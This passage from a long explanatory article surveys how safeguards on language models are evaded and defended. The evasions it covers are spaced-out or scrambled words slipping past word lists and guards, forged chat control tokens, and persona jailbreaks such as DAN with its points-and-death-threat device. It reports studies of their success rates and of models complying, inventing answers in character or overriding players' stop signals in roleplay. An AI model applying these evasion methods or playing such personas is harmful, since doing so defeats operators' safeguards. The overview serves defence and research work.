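| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94 | 75 | 16 | 90 | 89 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96 | 69 | 12 | 83 | 82 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 50 | 3 | 72 | 66 | 20 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94 | 48 | 1 | 41 | 43 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94 | 63 | 7 | 36 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93 | 46 | 2 | 14 | 19 | 1 |

All six models did about equally well on undamaged text, so a good score there is a poor guide to how well a model will handle damaged text. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90% of the problems when every word longer than two letters was an anagram, which most people would find very hard to read. Earlier, *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) had found that only GPT-4, among the models it tested, could restore fully scrambled words almost perfectly.

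Typos did more harm than shuffling because they destroyed information. An anagram of "pineapple" still has all its letters, but "piseppkle" has two of them replaced with wrong ones. Typos still hurt newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on the same collection of problems fell from 85% to 71% with mild keyboard errors and to 57% with another kind of typo. Filler text that lengthened the prompt but left its words intact had almost no effect.

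Zhuo and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of unusual tokens and noise. When they split undamaged problems into single-character tokens, Qwen3-30B still solved 91%, compared with 94% normally, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 88% instead of 94%. Splitting the tokens therefore had only a small effect by itself, and the extra or missing characters caused most of the drop in accuracy.

Some of the models' success came from rewriting the problem. When problems had one invisible character per visible one, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned-up version in about two thirds of its answers. It got about half of those right, compared with a third of the others. Easier problems also being easier to rewrite could explain that difference, but the researchers also tested rewriting directly. Telling the model to remove the noise first raised its overall accuracy from 43% to 66%, and showing it an example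 raised it to 79%.

Rewriting cannot be the whole explanation, because the model has to recognise the words before it can write them down. Qwen3-30B wrote "the" as a single token rather than letter by letter, even after an example that used single letters. Consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings, Zhuo and colleagues concluded that models recover words internally, without following an explicit rule. They also suggested that models tolerate shuffling because many of them represent position in a way that treats neighbouring letters as close together, but they did not test this.

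Two side experiments by Zhuo and colleagues suggest that models should handle ordinary spaces fairly easily, though the researchers did not test them. In one, Qwen3-30B solved 67% of problems when they repeated a single invisible character, but 2% when they drew from all 256 kinds. Spacing also repeats a single character. In the other, they put a visible "A" after every character, and accuracy fell to 3%. The tokenizer had often merged the "A" with a neighbouring letter, which hid the original letters inside misleading tokens. Spaces do not cause this, because the tokenizer keeps the letters on either side of a space apart.

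The scores may overstate how well models read damaged text in general, because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and a model trained on a problem might recognise it from a few words that are still readable. But a maths problem with every word damaged is a harder test than a normal message with one word spaced out.

### Refusals, misreadings and the answer

Spacing out a word gets it past a word list but doesn't defeat the model's safety training. The model may still recognise the request and refuse, as GPT-4 mostly did with leetspeak and missing vowels in 2023. If a model recovers "pineapple" in its early layers, whatever normally leads it to refuse can respond to the recovered word.

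There are exceptions, because safety training may not cover every form of text that a model can read (the mismatched generalisation of the 2023 theory). *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) cites work by Geh and colleagues, who got past models' safety training by splitting harmful English text into tokens in unusual ways, without changing the text itself. Geh and colleagues searched for splits that worked, whereas somebody who types spaces has to accept whatever the tokenizer produces.

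Refusals also seem to depend partly on vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts that meant the same without them. Disguising such a word might make a refusal less likely, or the model might recover the word and react as usual, but the study did not test disguised words.

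A weaker model may not understand the request at all. Zheng and colleagues gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters character-by-character input on 20 sets of questions. Qwen2.5 kept 91% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 79%, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 62%. Ghosh and Jyothi found average performance losses across 27 languages of 16% for Qwen3-8B, 21% for Gemma-3-12B and 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. Performance held up better in English than in most of the other languages, so a test in English may exaggerate how well the trick works in them.

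Zheng and colleagues also studied why models reply in ordinary spelling, which an output filter can read. They traced this to the training stage where a model learns to follow instructions. Models without that training treated the broken-up input as misspelt text and continued in the same style, with words such as "haviin", while models with it replied fluently. Their experiments suggest that the important part is learning to treat the user's message and the reply as separate turns, so that the model no longer has to imitate the user's spelling.

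The chance that a spaced-out request succeeds is the product of four rates: how often the input list misses it, how often the model understands it, how often the model answers instead of refusing, and how often the output filter misses the answer. Each rate applies only to requests that got past the previous stage. Suppose the list always misses the spaced-out word, the model understands 95% of requests and answers 3% of those, and the output filter misses half of the answers. The chance of success is then 1 × 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.5, or about 1.4%.

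Those figures are invented, and they assume the developer trained the model to refuse the request. Developers don't train models to refuse questions about pineapples. If an operator bans such a topic but doesn't mention the ban in the system prompt, the model will answer nearly every request it understands. The same calculation then gives about 48%, or 95% without an output filter. Spacing is therefore a much bigger problem for an operator who relies on a word list alone to enforce a rule than for one whose list backs up the model's training.

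### Classifier guards with the same weakness

Replacing the list with a trained classifier may not solve the problem. Classifier guards are often small so that they are fast and cheap to run, and small language models were the worst at recovering words from letters. A guard's training data may also have contained few examples of spaced-out text. In 2024, the researcher Aman Priyanshu found that Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier guard from Meta, missed attacks in spaced-out text, according to *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

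Meta's model card for the successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, describes a modified tokenizer meant to resist inserted spaces and broken-up tokens. In Meta's private test of jailbreak detection, with each guard set to flag 1% of harmless prompts by mistake, the old guard caught 21% of attacks and the new one caught 97.5%. Meta attributes that improvement to a change in how it trained the guard, not to the tokenizer, and the test did not measure spaced-out text separately. Meta also warns that attackers may develop new methods to get past the new guard.

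Llama Prompt Guard 2 flags only prompts that explicitly try to override a model's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. A message that just asks for a "p i n e a p p l e" recipe doesn't do this, so the guard should let it through even if it recognizes the word.

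## How spaced-out text is detected or restored

The simplest defence against "p i n e a p p l e" is to remove the spaces before checking the message. The operator can keep the existing word list and doesn't need a trained model. This is a form of normalisation, like converting text to lower case, but it is harder to do well because spaces show where words begin and end.

### Joining the letters

If a filter deletes every space, all 256 spacings of "pineapple" become the same nine letters, so a single blocklist entry catches them. But deleting spaces also joins neighbouring words. "Great eagle" becomes "greateagle", which contains "tea", so a filter with "tea" on its list would wrongly block it. Whole-word matching can't prevent this error because the text no longer has separate words.

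A more careful rule joins only runs of single letters, so it turns "p i n e a p p l e" into "pineapple" but leaves "great eagle" alone. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022) describes a program that applies this rule and also removes punctuation inserted inside words, unless the text looks like a web address.

The rule still makes some errors. In "bake a p i n e a p p l e", the word "a" is also a single letter, so the rule produces "bake apineapple". Substring matching still finds the banned word there, but whole-word matching doesn't. The rule also misses "pine apple" and "pi neap ple", which the cruder method would catch.

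An operator can limit the side effects of normalisation by checking a normalised copy of the message but sending the original to the model. If the model received the normalised copy instead, a teacher who asked why a pupil had written "c a t" with gaps would get a confused answer about "cat".

Normalisation can help both word lists and classifier guards. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a small guard for Polish text that labels five kinds of harmful content. The guard recognised only 41% of hateful test sentences with added spaces. They then wrote a program that joins spaced-out letters, collapses repeated ones and reverses leetspeak and lookalike characters, and tested the program on 520 harmful prompts.

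Inserting spaces lowered the guard's average F1 score across the five categories from 0.496 to 0.409, and the repair program brought it back to 0.485. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The inserted spaces changed 10% of the guard's labels without the repair and 2.4% with it.

Górski and his co-authors call this test a partly closed loop because their program reverses changes they made themselves. An attacker who knew the program's rules could choose a spacing the rules don't cover. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so the result also doesn't measure how often the repair would cause false positives.

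Added invisible characters are easier to remove than added spaces. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, tested a cleaning step that removes invisible characters and standardises the rest. The step restored 97% of the affected documents exactly, and the others differed only because standardising had changed characters that were in the original. A filter can delete all invisible characters because English text rarely needs them. But it has to keep the spaces between words, and in a fully spaced message it can't distinguish those from the added ones.

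For a trained guard, it also matters whether the operator normalises the training data, the incoming text or both. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which also concerns the detection of AI-written text, found that normalising incoming text worked well, but normalising the training data did harm because it removed disguised examples the detector could have learned from. The final version was trained on raw text and normalised only the text it had to check. It collapsed several spaces in a row into one, which would leave "p i n e a p p l e" unchanged.

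### Counting characters per token

Normalisation reverses only the disguises it was designed to handle. A more general way to detect disguised text is to divide the number of characters in a message by its number of tokens. This ratio is lower when the tokenizer has cut the disguised text into small pieces.

The table shows this ratio for a few examples, assuming that each normally written word is one token.

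| Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| p i n e a p p l e | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Please give me a recipe for pineapple cake | 42 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Please give me a recipe for p i n e a p p l e cake | 50 | 16 | 3.1 |
| pine apple | 10 | 2 | 5.0 |
| If I go to a | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |

In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) built a filter that flags any prompt whose ratio of characters to tokens is below a threshold. They collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each one in five ways: binary code, Base64, reversed text, leetspeak and a cipher that moves every letter three places along the alphabet. In one example, a passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in the cipher, so the ratio fell from 4.8 to 2.1.

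With the tokenizers of four models (Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), the filter's best thresholds lay between 2.69 and 2.92, and it sorted 99.7% to 99.9% of all prompts correctly. The filter adds almost no computation, because the service has to split the text into tokens anyway. Perplexity, an older measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, requires running a model and did not clearly separate the two groups of prompts by itself.

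These accuracy figures are higher than they would be in normal use, because five out of six prompts in the collection were disguised. Zychlinski and Kainan also measured accuracy separately for each disguise, using the normal prompts and an equal number of disguised ones. With each tokenizer, the accuracy was the same for binary, Base64, leetspeak and the cipher, which suggests that nearly all the errors were normal prompts wrongly flagged. If so, the filter flagged roughly 0.4% to 1.2% of normal prompts, depending on the tokenizer.

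Spaced-out letters were not among the five disguises. A fully spaced message should have a ratio of about 2, well below the thresholds, so the filter would probably catch it. But a message with a single spaced-out word can get past the filter, because the ordinary words raise the average. For example, the pineapple cake request in the third row of the table has a ratio of 3.1.

For such mixed messages, Zychlinski and Kainan propose a sliding window, which calculates the ratio of characters to tokens for a few neighbouring tokens at a time. Five tokens from the middle of "p i n e a p p l e" contain ten characters, counting the spaces, so their ratio is 2 and the filter flags them. However, short words can also produce a ratio below the threshold, as in "If I go to a", which would have a ratio of 2.4. The researchers give an example of the window but do not report how often it flags harmless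 text. The filter also can't detect "pine apple", because both pieces are ordinary words.

The method works poorly for Chinese and Arabic, where normal text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest identifying such text with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This tokenizer often splits one Chinese character into several tokens. Decoding each of those tokens separately produces more characters than the original text has, whereas for English the totals match. The filter can then exempt normal Chinese and Arabic, but this doesn't provide a way to detect disguised text in those languages.

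A low ratio shows only that the text has an unusual form. The operator can't use it to tell a disguised banned word from a harmless one, and still needs to work out what the message says.

### Training models on unusual tokens

A developer can also leave the text as it is and make the model that processes it less sensitive to how it is split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a given text the same way every time. If "pineapple" is always one token in training, the model is never trained on the word as "pine" plus "apple" or as nine separate letters, even though its vocabulary contains those pieces.

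Stochastic tokenisation provides that practice by randomly varying how text is split into tokens. In one version, the training software picks a token, replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text, and repeats this a set number of times. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this procedure favours some splits and can never produce others. They designed alternatives, including one that chooses evenly among all the ways to split a text with a given number of changes.

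Researchers tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters inside words. After ordinary training, the model answered 94% of the questions correctly with normal tokens, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points when the researchers split the questions at random. After training with evenly chosen splits, the drop was only 0.6 points at one setting, and accuracy on normal tokens did not fall.

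The researchers also searched for the splits most likely to make the model answer wrongly. These splits reduced the ordinarily trained model's accuracy to 6.1%, while a model trained on evenly chosen splits still reached 69.6%. The extra training doesn't make the model slower to run.

Showing a model a few examples in its prompt helped less but required no training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 70% of randomly split questions correctly after seeing ten solved examples with normal tokens. When the examples had random splits too, it answered about 82% correctly.

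Steger and colleagues tested only question answering, and they changed how the text was split into tokens, not the text itself. Their results suggest that a guard trained this way might read "p i n e a p p l e" better, but nobody has shown that it would. Training only the main model could widen the gap between what it and the guard can read.

One way to avoid that gap is to have the model that would answer a prompt grade it first, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *SelfGrader*, on a scale from 0 to 100. SelfGrader averages the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single number the model would write. This preserves information about how uncertain the model is.

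The model grades each prompt once for how malicious it is and once for how harmless it is, using graded examples in its instructions as a guide to the scale. SelfGrader combines the average malice grade (m) and the average harmlessness grade (b) as ½m + ½(100 − b) and blocks the prompt if the result is above 50. For example, a request that scores 80 for malice and 30 for harmlessness gets 40 + 35 = 75, so SelfGrader blocks it.

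Zhang and colleagues reported three measures:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of jailbreak attempts that get past both the guard and the model's own refusals, as judged by a separate model.
- **Pass guardrail rate** is the share of jailbreak prompts that the guard lets through, whether or not the model then answers.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless prompts that the guard blocks.

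On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, SelfGrader reduced the average attack success rate over six kinds of jailbreak from 10% without a guard to 0.11%. Its pass guardrail rate was 2.5% and its false positive rate was 1.9%. Without grading for harmlessness, the false positive rate rose to 29%.

The most relevant test used emoji to break up tokens. SelfGrader let through 2.2% of those prompts, while Meta's Llama Guard let through 90% when it checked only the prompts. Yet only 6.7% of attacks succeeded with Llama Guard, because the model refused most of the prompts the guard missed. The test did not include spaces, which break up tokens similarly but add no distracting symbols.

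SelfGrader is much slower than counting characters. It added 0.77 seconds per prompt on the researchers' hardware, nearly as long as the 0.86 seconds the model took without a guard. But it evaluates meaning as well as form, so it doesn't have to block a message just because the spacing is odd.

### Why control strings are easier to filter

String filters can work almost perfectly when there are few strings to block and each one has an effect only in its exact form. This is true of the marker tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Developers of open models publish the strings for these markers. If someone types one into a message, the tokenizer may turn it into the real marker, and the model may treat the text after it as a new message from somebody else.

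Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, found this weakness in all 256 chat tokenizers they examined. They generated 16,415 variants of the control strings by changing capitals, inserting spaces or invisible characters, and using other forms of the letters. Without a defence, 27.3% of the variants produced a real marker, but none did with filters that listed the control strings.

The five models in the main experiments had between 4 and 13 control tokens each, so they are easy to list in full. A variant that the filter misses can do this kind of harm only if the tokenizer turns it into a control token, which the defender can test in advance. There is no equivalent test for "pineapple", because a reader can recognize the word in many misspellings or understand "ananas", its name in several languages.

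Even for control strings, blocking the real markers did not stop every attack. In one experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in text the model was supposed to analyse. The instruction alone worked 62.5% of the time, averaged over five models. When it followed misspelt imitations of the markers, it worked 93% of the time, although the tokenizer treated the imitations as ordinary text. So even though the filter was guaranteed to block forged markers, the model could still respond to text that resembled them.

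The filters also damaged legitimate content. A programmer might ask a model to examine a log that contains control strings, and a filter that deletes them removes the text the programmer is asking about. Yang, Jang and Lim measured this with 200 tasks in which the model had to copy, identify, count or replace such strings. Models completed 8.5% of the tasks with no defence and 2.2% with a filter that deleted the strings. They completed about 23% when the filter replaced the strings with placeholders and about 24% when it used lookalike characters.

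The researchers' own method, which lets the strings through as ordinary text but stops them from becoming markers, reached 59.9%. On everyday tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the filters made almost no difference. The tests therefore show that filtering can ruin text about control strings, but they don't measure how often users send such text. Filtering banned words in natural language is likely to cause this problem more often, because people use those words for ordinary purposes.

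### When most flags are wrong

A more accurate detector can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags, just as a banned-word list can. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the violations in the earlier example of a service with 100 violations among a million daily messages, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other messages. Only 90 of its roughly 5,090 flags, or 1.8%, are correct.

The share of flags that are correct is the detector's precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives a general formula for it, which in simpler notation is

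precision = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of messages that break the rules (the base rate), S is the share of violations caught and F is the false positive rate. Here π is 0.0001, S is 0.9 and F is 0.005. Catching every violation would raise precision only to about 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 11,000.

The hypothetical rate of 0.5% is realistic for a good guard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.63% for a Polish guard on real user prompts. About 78% of that guard's flags were correct, a share that high because a few percent of the prompts were harmful. If only one message in 10,000 were a violation, a guard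 with the same false positive rate would be correct in fewer than 2% of its flags, even if it caught every violation.

Test collections with many harmful prompts can therefore be misleading. On the same user prompts, only 32% of the flags from another guard, HerBERT-PL-Guard, were correct. Yet Górski and colleagues found it the strongest of the systems they compared on public test sets, one of which was 44% harmful. They recommend testing a guard again on the kind of traffic it will receive.

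A second check can make a low-precision detector useful. In the invented example, the operator could send the 5,090 flagged messages to a slower model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If the two checks made unrelated errors, 81 violations and 50 harmless messages would remain flagged, so about 62% of the final flags would be correct. But the errors may well be related, since a strange-looking puzzle could cause errors in both checks.

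The filter would wrongly flag some groups of users more often than others. Programmers paste in short variable names and long strings of digits, which have few characters per token. Puzzle fans ask about anagrams and ciphers, teachers space out letters to show how to spell a word, and text copied from a designed page may contain a heading such as "C O N T E N T S". Someone who enters such text every day could be blocked repeatedly, while most users never notice the filter.

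Guard developers can add harmless disguised requests to their training data. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs disguised risky requests with similar-looking harmless ones, such as an oddly spaced question about nearby restaurants, a Base64 message to decode and a request for help pronouncing Chinese written in the Latin alphabet. A guard trained only on the risky half of each pair could learn to flag harmless requests just because they are disguised.

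An operator who uses simpler filters can get some of the same benefit by joining the letters and checking the word list when a message has a low character-per-token ratio, instead of blocking it immediately. The filter would then allow a spelling lesson on "c a t". It would still block one on "p i n e a p p l e", because that word is on the list and would be blocked in its normal spelling too.

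## What a persona prompt without moral constraints consists of

A persona prompt gives the model a character without moral constraints to play. The request can be stated openly and spelled normally. The persona helps only when the model itself would refuse, and it doesn't hide words from a filter as spacing them out does. If an operator has banned the word "pineapple", a word list will catch it in a question to an imaginary pirate as easily as in any other message.

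### Character, scenario and rules about the answer

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) calls the text around the request a roleplay wrapper and divides it into three parts: a persona, a scenario, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions. The table shows an example of each part for a chatbot that is not allowed to give out pineapple recipes.

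| Part | What it sets | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Who answers, and what that character is willing to do | A ship's cook who will explain any dish |
| Scenario | The situation in which the character speaks | The cook is planning dinner in a play about a long voyage |
| Rules about the answer | The task, the form of the reply and how to behave | Reply only in the cook's voice, as a numbered list |

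The user then adds the request, in this case for a pineapple cake recipe. Each of the other three parts can be present or absent, which gives 2^3 = 8 versions, including the bare request. Researchers can compare these versions to measure what each part contributes.

*GUARD* (2025) has a more detailed list of eight features of existing jailbreaks. They include the character's name, its abilities, a denial that it has limits, a preferred format, an obligation to answer, and reminders for when the model slips out of the role. None of the eight is a setting or a plot, so a persona prompt apparently needs little story.

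Most of these features are also common in harmless prompts. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of how models play roles in long conversations, told models to speak from the character's perspective, stay in character and not reveal that they were AI. Stronger signs of a jailbreak are the claim that normal rules don't apply to the character and the demand that it never refuse.

### "Do Anything Now" and its successors

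The best-known persona of this kind is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". A student identified only as Walker posted it on Reddit in December 2022, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). His prompt described an AI that had escaped the usual restrictions. Answering as DAN, ChatGPT named President Kennedy's supposed killers and gave an exact date and time when AI would escape human control.

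Walker told Business Insider that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that Walker had seen other users make "evil" versions of the chatbot and wanted a neutral one, partly because he thought the restrictions also blocked harmless content.

Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had responded to it, but the company declined to comment. Other Reddit users changed the wording until it worked again and numbered their versions. DAN 5.0, which appeared on 4 February 2023, added a game in which the character began with 35 points and lost some whenever it left the role, with the threat that it would cease to exist if it ran out.

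Users could not carry out that threat, yet many reported that it worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model was only producing likely next words. In written text, a person who receives a death threat often gives in. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence that the game worked was users' posts, and nobody had compared the prompt with and without the threat.

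DAN 6.0 and a persona called SAM soon followed, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. Early in 2023, a user named Albert set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked, as Fortune reported that April.

### 1,405 jailbreaks from the first year of ChatGPT

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of these early prompts, *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and three websites, and in two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly because users had posted them under that label. The collection has gaps, since its earliest DAN prompt dates from 8 January 2023, some weeks after Walker's post.

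Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept producing them for more than 100 days.

The researchers measured how similar prompts were by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into another, then grouped those that were similar enough. This produced 131 groups of prompts, called "communities". About 91% contained fewer than nine prompts. The researchers named the 11 larger ones and studied them in detail.

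The "Basic" community contained DAN and its close variants, which mainly repeated that the character had no rules to follow. These prompts averaged 426 tokens. Prompts in the "Advanced" community averaged 934 tokens and added other devices, such as a claim that ChatGPT was running in a special developer mode and a demand that it make up an answer if it didn't know one. Prompts in another community had one character reply normally and a second always contradict it. Prompts in two communities that appeared after May 2023 presented the conversation as an exception to the usual ethical rules or required the answer to be written as a story.

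Jailbreaks also grew longer over the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated models. They averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as many as ordinary prompts. People shared most of them on Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September more than three quarters came from websites that collect prompts.

For their main test, Shen and colleagues used 390 questions in 13 categories prohibited by OpenAI's usage policy. They combined each question with 55 jailbreaks, five from each large community, and asked each combination five times, for a total of 390 × 55 × 5 = 107,250 samples per model. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the topic was not enough. The table shows the success rates for six models, all from 2022 or 2023.

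| Model | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 |

The first column is high because the policy covered subjects the models readily discussed, such as legal opinions and political lobbying. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without any jailbreak, so jailbreaks had few refusals to overcome. The questions about illegal activity are a better test. GPT-4 answered 1% of those without a jailbreak, 54% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the most effective one.

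A persona could also reduce compliance. On the lobbying questions, jailbreaks lowered GPT-3.5's compliance rate from 97% to 90%. In one case, the model declined to write campaign emails because the character it was playing existed for a different purpose.

The researchers repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 67% on the June 2023 version, almost the same as in March, but only 10% on the November version. The rate for plain questions stayed at 41% to 42% throughout, so the model had not become more cautious in general. When the researchers wrapped a simple sum in some of the failed jailbreaks, the November version refused to answer. They suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text regardless of the question.

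### Why a list of names or phrases fails

Rewording a known jailbreak can get it past a safeguard that recognises the original. When Shen and colleagues changed a small share of the words in the most effective jailbreak, its success rate on the November version rose from 48% to as much as 86%. A list of banned words would be even easier to get around.

If an operator bans "DAN" with a filter that ignores case and matches substrings, the filter also blocks "dance", "danger" and "Jordan". If it matches only whole words, it still blocks messages that mention anyone called Dan. Neither version catches the SAM persona, and banning that name too would block messages that mention people called Sam. Banning AIM, one of the most effective personas in the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, would block messages that contain the ordinary word "aim".

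Changing the character's name has little effect on how well the prompt works. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Don't Listen To Me* that many variants of DAN differed only in the name, yet worked about equally well.

Filtering by a list of the other words in these prompts is not much better. The most distinctive terms in the large communities included "character", "always", "never", "response" and "user", which are also common in harmless instructions. Some communities used "illegal" and "unethical" often enough for a list to catch them, but it would also catch harmless prompts, such as law students' questions. Most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so a trained classifier would also have trouble telling them apart.

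Classifier guards of the time did little against the average jailbreak. On GPT-3.5, OpenAI's moderation service lowered the average success rate by 9 percentage points, and two other guards lowered it by 3 and 2 points. However, the moderation service lowered the success rate of the most effective jailbreak by 43 points.

Checking the model's answers against a profanity list would mainly catch characters that the user had told to swear, and could miss restricted help in a polite answer. A separate classifier found toxicity in more than 22% of replies to the community of prompts that demanded swearing, compared with 0.01% of replies to the basic DAN prompts.

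### Who answers, who asks and what the request is for

A persona prompt gives the model a character to answer as. Two other kinds of prompt look similar but instead make a claim about the user or the purpose of the request, as when a user claims to own the recipe chatbot or says that the pineapple recipe is for a museum exhibition.

An operator can sometimes check who is asking by looking at the user's account, but the model usually cannot verify a stated purpose. There is nothing to check about a fictional cook, so the safeguard has to judge the request and the answer.

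Yu and colleagues sorted 448 jailbreaks from public sources into five categories. In 218 of them, the user told the model to simulate another AI or a special mode of itself, and 141 used other kinds of role-play. Together these two categories make up 80% of the collection. Another 42 dictated the form of the reply, 37 combined several strategies, and only 10 disguised the user's purpose.

A single prompt can change several of these things. AIM invents a character for the model and also casts the person asking as Niccolò Machiavelli, the Renaissance writer known for ruthless political advice. When the researchers gave the model's character an ordinary name, the prompt worked about as well. Renaming the person asking weakened it slightly more, possibly because Machiavelli's name suggests indifference to morality. Removing either the descriptions of the character as immoral or the insistence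 that it never refuse reduced the share of requests the model didn't refuse by almost half. These results come from one prompt, tested only on requests for misinformation, so other personas may depend on different parts.

### Jailbreaks written by beginners

Yu and colleagues also tested whether people need expertise to write a jailbreak. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaks at 5 or less out of 10. The researchers called this half novices and the rest experts, although few of the experts rated themselves 8 or higher. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

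Every participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to help create a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples, and participants could try as often as they liked. Human annotators then scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

Of the 46 novices, 39 tried the plain request at some point, and it always failed. Many then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too. Novices also came up with role-play and simulated AIs on their own, and some got detailed answers. Their ideas were more varied than those of the experts, who tended to imitate known jailbreaks and even reused names such as DAN. Some novices claimed that the fake story would protect people, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

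Experts still reached the higher scores more often than novices and more often succeeded in several different ways, while some novices never got past a refusal. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12).

In the study, some beginners jailbroke a 2023 model, but their task, getting it to write a fake news story, was fairly easy. Across the researchers' five categories of jailbreak, the models failed to refuse 31% to 40% of requests for misinformation, compared with 20% to 29% of all requests. A fake news story also resembles ordinary fiction, which chatbots often write. The beginners' success is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have obtained instructions for something dangerous.

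The overall success rates of 20% to 29% are far below the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though Yu and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal, however uninformative, as a success. Part of the gap arises because Shen and colleagues included many questions that the models would answer without a jailbreak. They also took their jailbreaks from the most widely copied families, which had probably spread because they worked.

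The two studies also seem to disagree about length. Yu and colleagues found that longer jailbreaks tended to work better, with a rank correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16, which was not statistically significant, but they tested only 55 prompts and could easily have missed a weak relationship. Longer prompts may work better mostly because they have room for more devices.

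### Playing the role and refusing the request

The model doesn't simply ignore such prompts because developers train it to follow instructions about roles as well as to refuse, a case of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. In its published rules, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe partial answer. "Talk like a ship's cook" is an instruction the model should follow. If the user then asks the cook a forbidden question, the model can satisfy both aims by declining in the cook's voice. A rule that the cook never declines is meant to prevent this.

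The pull also works in the other direction, and can spoil legitimate fiction. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Their prompt had the same parts as a persona jailbreak: a character profile, a scene, and a rule that all output must keep the character's tone. Another language model marked each inconsistency with the character on a scale from 1 to 5. The score was

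S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of these marks, M is the largest one and T is the number of times the character spoke. For example, a character with two inconsistencies marked 1 and 3 who spoke twice would get 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 3.

Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which fits the pattern, but they didn't compare the same model with and without it. Villains also made up only 2.6% of the collection the characters came from, so the models may simply have seen fewer examples of them.

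Models resolve the conflict in different ways. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) told three models to play a menacing character in a game, stay in the role and respect any signal from the player that the scene had gone too far. Another model acted as the player. The open models Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B overrode the player's signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed in the opposite way, dropping the character in 73%. Training a model to hold a role more firmly could therefore make it better at acting but less safe.

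### Villains, historical figures and company assistants

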